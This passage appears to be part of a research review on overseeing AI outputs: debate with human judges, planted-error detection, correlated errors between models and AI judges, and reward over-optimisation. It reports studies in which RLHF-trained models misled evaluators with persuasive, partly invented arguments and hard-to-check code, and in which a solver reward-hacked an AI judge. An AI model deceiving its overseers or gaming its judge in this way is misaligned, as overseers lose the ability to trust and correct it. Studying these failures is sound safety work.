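Showing raters the case against a verdict might also reduce over-reliance. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors, so that a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone can still get it right.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this in experiments with 507 people recruited through Prolific. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. For each question, the researchers wrote one true and one false statement. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory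 research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable.

Participants chose the statement they believed and said how confident they were. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and participants then chose again. In the comparison condition, a single copy of the model argued for one of the statements, true or false, and the participant could ask it questions.

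| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, group decides by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, group decides by confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the small decline with a single adviser was not. The single adviser made people more confident but no more accurate. This is much like the DeepMind result, in which an explanation for one verdict persuaded people whether or not the verdict was true.

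The evidence that debate is better than a single adviser is weaker than the table suggests. The debate group started well below 50%, while the other groups started at 50% to 52%, so some of its gain may be a recovery from an unlucky start. The reported percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group, so a nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. However, a separate set of participants, who read a debate before discussing it with others, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. That gain wasn't significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, but it is consistent with debate helping.

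The researchers calculated the voting results by combining individual answers into group decisions, without running a separate experiment. A weighted vote counts each answer in proportion to the person's stated confidence, so one person who is 90% confident outweighs two who are each 40% confident. This can work because participants who gave a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% of all participants. Group discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

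Even with a debate and a weighted vote, people were much less accurate than the AI models. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, chose the true statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate, and GPT-5.2 did about as well. The facts were probably in the models' training data. A developer who only wanted correct answers to these questions would have done better to ask a model directly. Debate is meant for cases in which nobody knows whether to trust the model's own answer, so the relevant comparison is with an unaided person or a single adviser.

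Other debate experiments have had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, short debates didn't help people answer difficult questions about a text in the first experiments, but debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. In the DeepMind study's debate condition, raters saw one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. They were right on 64.9% of the uncertain sentences, no better than without help. Raters didn't over-rely on the AI, but they seem to have largely ignored the arguments. Jain and colleagues point out that raters had a lot of text to read with two arguments, and that the model hadn't been trained to argue both sides.

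These results fit the idea that debate helps when it supplies information the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues' participants knew little about the topics, whereas the DeepMind raters could look up each claim. Debate can also be used to train models, but evaluating that use requires separate evidence about what the models learn from it.

### Errors planted in an assistant's judgements

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured over-reliance on an AI system by planting errors in its judgements. The system, also called EduPanel, watches a teaching video and scores it from 1 to 5 on aspects such as factual accuracy, use of examples and suitability for a particular kind of student. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten aspects each. In a second round, they saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own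 scores.

The researchers altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They analyzed 26 of these planted errors, after removing cases that an expert couldn't check from the video. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores.

An expert counted as catching an error if they rated their agreement with the AI's score at 1 or 2 out of 5. By this measure, experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. They noticed larger errors more often, catching 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

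The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors, compared with the 29% of major errors that the *BMJ*'s reviewers found in their first paper. But the experts had an easier task, because they had already scored the same aspect of the same video and were asked to consider each AI score in turn.

An expert's objection is less likely to be correct when the AI makes fewer errors. In this test, about a quarter of the scores contained a planted error, and roughly 59% of the experts' objections were correct. Before the researchers planted errors, only about 8% of EduPanel's scores were wrong by two points or more. If experts detected those errors at the same rate, only about 28% of their objections would be correct.

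The assistant also found errors that the experts had missed. One biology video said that DNA replication happens in an early stage of meiosis, the division that produces egg and sperm cells, when it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the first round, but EduPanel flagged it.

On scores that the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's work. But no group scored the videos a second time without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The experts also agreed with each other more in the second round, but this is weak evidence that they had become more accurate, because they had all read the same AI comments.

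The study doesn't settle whether the assisted experts were better than the AI alone. The figures above use reference scores that a researcher chose after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. Against those scores, EduPanel alone had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.73 for the assisted experts, but the AI's comments may have pulled the reference scores towards the AI's own scores. When Dong and colleagues instead used a consensus of the experts' first-round scores, the average error was 0.85 for the AI and 0.68 for the assisted experts, but this standard favours the experts because they helped to set it.

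Experts seldom changed their own scores, even when they disagreed with the AI. They revised 17% of their scores where the AI was about right and 21% where it had a planted error. Only about a sixth of the latter revisions moved towards the planted score and away from the reference, so the planted errors misled experts in about 4% of cases.

Over-reliance was much less common here than in the DeepMind study, where raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict before answering. Jain and colleagues mention earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make their own decision first, as EduPanel's experts did. Deciding first may also have limited how much the advice helped. When the AI's score was about right, the experts moved their own score in the right direction only 16% of the time.

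## Measurements of errors shared by models and their AI checkers

EduPanel found a mistake about meiosis that all 12 experts had accepted. But an AI checker can find most errors and still rarely find one that people missed. If it resembles the model it checks, it may overlook the kinds of error that the model makes. Some of those errors also look right to people, and then nobody reports them.

A second AI checker, like a second human reviewer, adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about AI code review, noting that two models from the same family share an architecture, training text and training rewards. Researchers have to measure how much the models' errors overlap.

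### Detection among surviving errors

A checker's value depends on what share it finds of the errors that every other check has missed. Suppose a model's answers contain 100 errors. A human rater finds 60 of them, and two critique models each find 70.

| | Found among the rater's 60 | Found among the other 40 | Detection rate, all errors | Detection rate, surviving errors | Errors nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
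| Critic A | 58 | 12 | 70% | 30% | 28 |
| Critic B | 42 | 28 | 70% | 70% | 12 |

Critic A mostly repeats what the rater has already found. If a third critic found only half of all the errors, but 30 of the 40 that the rater missed, it would be more useful than either of the other two because only ten errors would remain undetected.

The average rate can also mislead if the errors in the test differ from the ones models make. A critic might find 90% of the bugs people plant in code but far fewer of the bugs a model writes. To measure directly how many surviving errors a critic catches, researchers need a list of errors that the other checks missed, which is hard to get. Most studies therefore measure how often different models make the same mistakes.

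### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The comparison covered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because accurate models agree on most questions by being right. On HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford, each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time, but the models tested agreed 60% of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

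Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who get a question wrong would probably also pick the same wrong option more often than chance, but the study has no human comparison. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error.

Using models from different companies helped little on HELM, where two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect. According to the study's regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors 13.5 points more often than two average models, even if different companies made them. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company (7 points) and a shared architecture (8 points)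 mattered more than accuracy (5 points).

More recent tests also find that models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, including most of the questions the vote got wrong.

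In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters by the formula for the effective number of raters. Earlier research puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

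### When similar models judge each other

Shared mistakes matter for feedback because a judge without the right answer has to rely on its own judgment. Kim, Garg and colleagues showed this by using a strong model as the judge and its answers as the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because right answers that the judge had missed counted as wrong.

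Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that read written answers. The researchers first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because two models are accurate. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If two models with the same accuracy match on 91% instead, their similarity score is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The researchers' measure, CAPA, follows the same logic, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

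Goel and colleagues had nine AI models judge whether other models' answers to 8,707 hard questions were correct. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more like them. The correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for the accuracy of the models being judged.

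They also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, a developer will have fewer dissimilar checkers to choose from just as people find it harder to check outputs themselves. But these findings are correlations, and showing that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less like its judge without changing its ability, which nobody knows how to do yet.

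### Judges and their own answers

A model's most similar judge is itself, and several studies have reported self-preference, in which a model acting as judge favours its own outputs. Some of this preference is legitimate, because a good model's answers are often better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with separate "gold" judgements of the same answers, and counts only the difference as bias.

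Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found another problem with the earlier measurements. A judge that answered a question wrongly may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, so it will sometimes guess and vote for its own wrong answer. The researchers tested this by replacing the judge's poor answer with an equally poor one from another model and having the judge vote again. A preference for that answer can't be self-preference, because the judge didn't write it.

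They repeated four earlier studies with this control. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining effect varied between models. On one set of everyday requests, Qwen2.5-32B assigned an average probability of 22% to its own inferior answers being better, compared with about 10% for other models' inferior answers. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers less support than it gave other models' wrong answers.

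These results suggest less favouritism than the earlier studies reported, but they don't help a developer much. A judge that can't solve a problem will still accept wrong answers to it, whoever wrote them. If the judge is the model in training or a closely related model, it will be least reliable on the questions that the model in training gets wrong.

The evidence is mixed on whether hiding the author's name stops AI judges from favoring their own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections in a task with no right answer. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked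 its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and revealing the authors' names changed the effect by only about 8%, in the direction of less bias. Hiding the name doesn't remove the beliefs and habits of phrasing in a written medical answer, which the judge may share.

### Judges built in a different way

A developer might look for a checker that works differently from a language model. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three ordinary language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, using essays, dialogues and other items that people had already rated. The decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation.

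The researchers took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of items rated on graded scales. The ordinary judges repeated Jev's wrong rating in 96.0% of their verdicts and the Decider's in 86.5%. If the errors had been independent, the figures would have been about 50% and 48%. The researchers calculated these baselines by counting how often a judge gave the same wrong rating to other items with the same human rating. The baselines are high because this method allows for general tendencies such as harshness.

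This overlap makes it less useful to have one kind of judge back up the other. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which a decision model kept the verdicts it was confident about and passed the rest to one of these ordinary judges. Even when they chose the confidence threshold with hindsight, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. The system could save a lot of money because decision models are far cheaper, but the verdicts the decision model kept were the ones most likely to contain shared errors.

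Some of those errors may be defensible ratings. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items the raters had disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions didn't mention. The two kinds of judge were also less separate than their designs suggest, because the Decider is a modified version of an existing language model and its developers used an OpenAI model to label some of its training data.

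### A second review by another model

If two reviews by the same model miss the same errors, replacing one with a review by a different model might catch more. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material and planted the errors. New sessions of Claude and models from OpenAI and Google then reviewed it.

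In the main comparison, a first Claude review found 56 errors and missed 94. The table shows what a second review added. We calculated the third column from Song's counts.

| Second reviewer | Found working alone, of 150 | Found among the 94 survivors | Found by both reviews together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, in another new session | 29 or 37 (19% or 25%) | 8 (9%) | 64 (42.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 64 (43%) | 29 (31%) | 85 (56.7%) |

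The two second reviewers, Claude and GPT-5.4, both did worse on the surviving errors than on errors in general. Claude's detection rate fell by more than half and GPT-5.4's by about a quarter. They still missed many of the same errors; if their misses had been independent, they would have found about 64% between them.

GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer of this material than Claude, since one GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews combined. The experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.4 helped because it was a different model. On the 29 pieces where Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model that also came from a different developer, did no better than Claude on Claude's own work.

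Song worked alone and lists several other weaknesses. A program matched the reviews to the planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The keywords were Korean, but 20 of the 30 reviews in Claude's first run were in English, so the program may have undercounted what Claude found. The table also shows one of the best pairings among the available runs. And because Claude planted the errors, the experiment can't show how well any reviewer finds mistakes Claude makes unknowingly.

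Song's experiment also gives little sign that a reviewer finds new errors in a fresh context, meaning a new session where it can't see the conversation that produced the work. Claude's F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, was 28.6% in new sessions and 27.1% in the original ones. The difference wasn't significant, and the two kinds of review found largely the same errors. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly lower than a review in a new session, so a fresh context may avoid the harm of asking a model to look again.

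### What a different developer's model changes

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers. They estimated how much a model's accuracy would rise if it kept trying until a checker accepted its answer. The estimated gain was smallest when a model checked itself, larger when the checker was another model from its family, and largest when the checker came from a different family. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from other models in their family.

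One explanation is that a strong model has already checked its work. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. If an error remains after such checking, the same model has already missed it once. But the HumanEval tests showed that a strong model's errors are harder for any checker to find, and the solutions from other families included weaker models' easier errors. That difference in difficulty may explain some of the advantage of checking across families.

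Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested two strong models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, as both writers and reviewers of code. Each model wrote programs for 116 problems, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's without running them. For each draft, the reviewer submitted either the original program or a corrected one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Pass rate, before and after |
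|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% to 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% to 84.5% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% to 82.8% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% to 91.4% |

GPT-5.5, a reviewer from another developer, fixed no more of Claude's wrong drafts than Claude itself did, although ten drafts are too few for a firm conclusion. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 programs that had worked. Claude greatly improved GPT-5.5's results, but it may have done so by solving the problems from scratch, since it passed 91.4% of them alone, slightly more than when it reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts.

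A reviewer from another developer can also raise false alarms of its own. In Song's experiment, about 9% of these reviewers' false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge, according to an unvalidated keyword count. Most of those were claims that real features or tools of the model that wrote the material didn't exist.

The two experiments support choosing a checker mainly for its ability on the task. A model of similar ability from a different developer may find some additional errors, as the overlap figures for AI reviewers of papers also suggest, but anyone using one should measure how many of the remaining errors it finds.

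### Errors a judge has no evidence for

Judges can also share a blind spot because they all lack the same information. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant found three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

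No judge, however capable, could find this error from the reply alone. Two judges from different developers would both miss it, so a study that showed them only the reply would record a correlated error. Showing them the passages would fix this, but an error that comes from shared training may remain no matter how much the judges can see.

Kumar and colleagues, who work at an AI evaluation company, tested three judges with and without the source text. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. On one collection of claims with known errors, their balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source text, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty claims that a judge flagged and the share of sound claims that it left alone, so guessing would score 50%.

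In one test, judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source text kept 98% of the detection rate they had with the full text. But when judges of news summaries saw a correct reference summary alongside the article, they lost 82% of the precision they had gained from seeing the article, perhaps because a judge can mistake a legitimate difference between two summaries for an error.

Feedback from a judge without the relevant information can also make an output worse. In a test of following instructions, a model's first answers met 84% of the requirements. After it revised them using reports from a judge that hadn't seen the task, they met only 70%. The revised answers met 87% when the model was just told to revise, and 90% when it was given a program's exact list of failed requirements. Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, but reports from a judge that saw the user's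 request but not the detailed requirements did almost as much damage. On arithmetic problems, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers wrote down 83 specific predictions before running their experiments. They tested 81, and only 32 came out as strongly as predicted. The advantage of seeing the source appeared with all three judges, so it is better supported than the theory behind the predictions.

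AI judges can be very good at finding errors when the evidence is in plain view. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Some recommendations broke one requirement, and a customer review on the same page always revealed it. The models rejected more than 99% of the faulty recommendations, even when an accompanying explanation falsely claimed that someone had checked the requirement. But false alarm rates varied widely. One model wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations that came without an explanation and 96% of those that came with the most detailed one, while the rates for the two strongest models hardly changed. These errors were simple, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how well models catch errors that take long reasoning to find.

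For code, a written specification can serve the same purpose as the source passages. Without one, as *The Specification as Quality Gate* points out, a reviewer can only compare the program with itself. If the request was for a discount on orders over $100 and the program applies it from $100 upwards, the code will look consistent to any reviewer who hasn't seen the request. Running the program helps only if somebody knows what it should return for an order of exactly $100. If a model writes both the program and its tests from the same misreading, the program will pass.

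### Training critics on errors that models miss

When a judge misses an error despite having all the evidence, a developer can try to train it to do better. CriticGPT was trained on planted bugs that an existing critic had missed at least once, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

That result suggests that training can change which errors a critic finds, but none of the CriticGPT experiments measured how often the critic detects errors that the raters missed. A better test would use such errors discovered later, for example when a program failed in use, and count how many the critic could have caught.

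Planted errors are also limited as training material because contractors can plant only errors they recognize. If contractors misunderstand how a software library handles time zones and models make the same mistake, nobody will plant it, and a contractor may even mark down a critique that correctly points it out. Running the code on a date when the clocks change could reveal the mistake.

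## Training experiments: what models learn from the feedback

Training tends to remove the errors that raters notice and leave those they overlook, so a detection rate measured before training may overstate the share of errors that raters catch in the model's later outputs.

### How training changes the errors that remain

Suppose a model's answers contain 100 errors, 70 obvious and 30 hidden. Raters detect 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the hidden ones, and each round of training removes exactly the errors they detect.

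| | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 30 | 59% |
| After one round | 14 | 27 | 34% |
| After two rounds | 3 | 24 | 17% |

The raters are as good as they were at the start and the model has improved a lot, but the detection rate has dropped from 59% to 17%. So a falling detection rate doesn't by itself show that training has done harm. Training does harm when it adds hidden errors, for example because a confident wrong answer earns more reward than an admission of doubt. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know which outputs are correct and compare raters' verdicts on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

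### Over-optimising a reward model

Over-optimisation means training so hard towards an imperfect measure of quality that quality itself gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it using a large "gold" reward model in place of paid human raters. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to predict those choices. They then trained a language model to score well on one of the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

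The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. It closely followed this formula:

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from the starting model's. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at log d = α/β − 1. It falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance, so a developer who can't see the gold score could train past the peak and lose the whole gain.

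Larger reward models had a smaller β, which makes the peak later and higher. More preference data also helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the amount of data. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance from that model. It worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

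Random mistakes in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. If its score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would keep rising with it, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

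Developers can counter this by collecting fresh labels as the model changes. If α and β stay the same, the formula predicts that splitting the training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. But new labels correct only the reward model's mistakes in predicting the raters' judgments. If the raters overlook an error, they will probably overlook it again in the next round.

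Gao and colleagues say their experiment's main limitation is that it left out that second kind of failure. Their gold model was right by definition, whereas real raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

The same rise and fall occurs with methods such as DPO, which train directly on raters' choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to such methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

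### When people judge the trained model

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the part that Gao and colleagues left out. People judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own tests.

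The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model built from people's judgements of the same task and once with one built from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because their evaluators also tended to rely on a few simple tests.

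After training, people approved the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. We calculated the detection rates in the table from the reported false positive rates, which cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs detected, before and after | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
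|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of the same task | 59.0% to 34.9% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 53.3% to 29.8% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming | 70.4% to 52.1% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

The detection rate dropped because the wrong outputs had become more convincing. The drop can't be due to training having removed the easy errors, because both rates cover the same questions. In the first row, people did worse than chance, so a majority vote among them would probably not have helped.

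The evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. The trained reading model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more persuasive evidence, some of it invented. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than training in general.

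The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. The evaluators were short of time, judged one output at a time, and had no critique model. The programming reward was weaker than the test suites developers can build. The experiment is good evidence that detection rates can fall by around 20 points during ordinary RLHF, but it didn't measure how far they fall when evaluators have more time or help.

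### Better labels from a critic

CriticGPT was meant to help human raters catch bugs, but its developers, McAleese and colleagues, did not test whether its critiques led to a better trained model. They write that the ideal experiment would run RLHF with and without critiques for the raters and compare the resulting models. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better model. They also write that it might not, because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which the model would then learn to exploit. The closest later experiments use an AI judge in place of the human raters.

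In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied only the labels. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debate condition, a critic first stated whether it agreed with the solution and argued its case. In the main baseline, called consultancy, the judge saw only the strong model's defence of its own work.

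The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of a score for recognising correct solutions and a score for recognising incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything therefore does badly.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Debate compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
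| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant |

Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. For training, approving fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat it. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

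These gains are measured against consultancy, a weak baseline because a one-sided defence tends to make judges approve more solutions, including wrong ones. In the first three rows, debate probably also beat judging the solution alone, because the critic recognised errors better than a judge that saw only the solution, and judges that saw the critic came within three points of its score. In the last two rows, the critic had no real advantage over a judge that saw only the solution. The judges in those two rows also checked less for themselves when a critic was present. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had verified the solution in 67% to 82% of cases under consultancy but in only 16% to 31% under debate. Human fact-checkers who saw an AI's verdict over-relied on it in a similar way.

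Five pairings are too few to establish exactly when debate helps. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update that adds a mathematics task, describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

No model was trained on these labels, and a modest improvement in the labels may not carry over to a model trained on them. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove that even a few wrong verdicts from a debate judge can leave the learner with a large error.

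### Training against a judge with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train a model this way. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting flaws in how it is assigned. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI judge in place of human raters. The Google DeepMind team used competition-style mathematics problems so that they could compare the judge's verdicts with the true answers. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

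In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In debate, a critic first argued against the solution, and its reward was the share of votes that went against the solver. The same model learned to be both solver and critic. A third version, which trained on the true answers, showed roughly how well the model could do with perfect feedback.

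| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and perfect feedback. The gain is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than what happened after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, accuracy fell while reward kept rising, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Under debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

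The judge's verdicts in the baseline also became less and less related to the truth, although the judge never changed. The solver learned to write text that influenced the judge without solving the problem, and by 60% of the way through training, one such habit appeared in nearly every solution. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Slower training may explain part of this difference, since the debate version used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the solver.

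Two other methods that might have helped did worse than the baseline. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the solver learned to exploit it faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. When the solver had to write in numbered steps of limited length, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. Comparison and short steps can make errors easier to find in a fixed set of outputs, but neither protected the judge once the solver was trained against it.

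Debate worked only with a limit on the length of critiques. Without one, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Even with the limit, the critic learned to follow its reward instead of its instructions. One version of its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but late in training the critic rarely did.

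It is unclear whether the critic has to be trained. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, critics that didn't learn gave no improvement over the baseline. But they also cite work by Gould and colleagues that imitated training by selecting the best of many attempts. In that work, adding a critique improved accuracy, and optimising the critic as well added little more.

Letting the solver reply to the critique helped a weaker judge but made no difference with a stronger one. The researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. With the reply, this judge's verdicts stayed more accurate than with the critique alone, and accuracy on the problems nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge.

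Earlier debate training used reading-comprehension questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that this training made judges more accurate, but its debaters argued for assigned answers, whereas Kenton and colleagues' solver wrote its own. Mathematics is still a favourable test for debate because a critic can point to a definite mistake. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble recognising persuasive but unsound arguments in tasks without a clear right answer.

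### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

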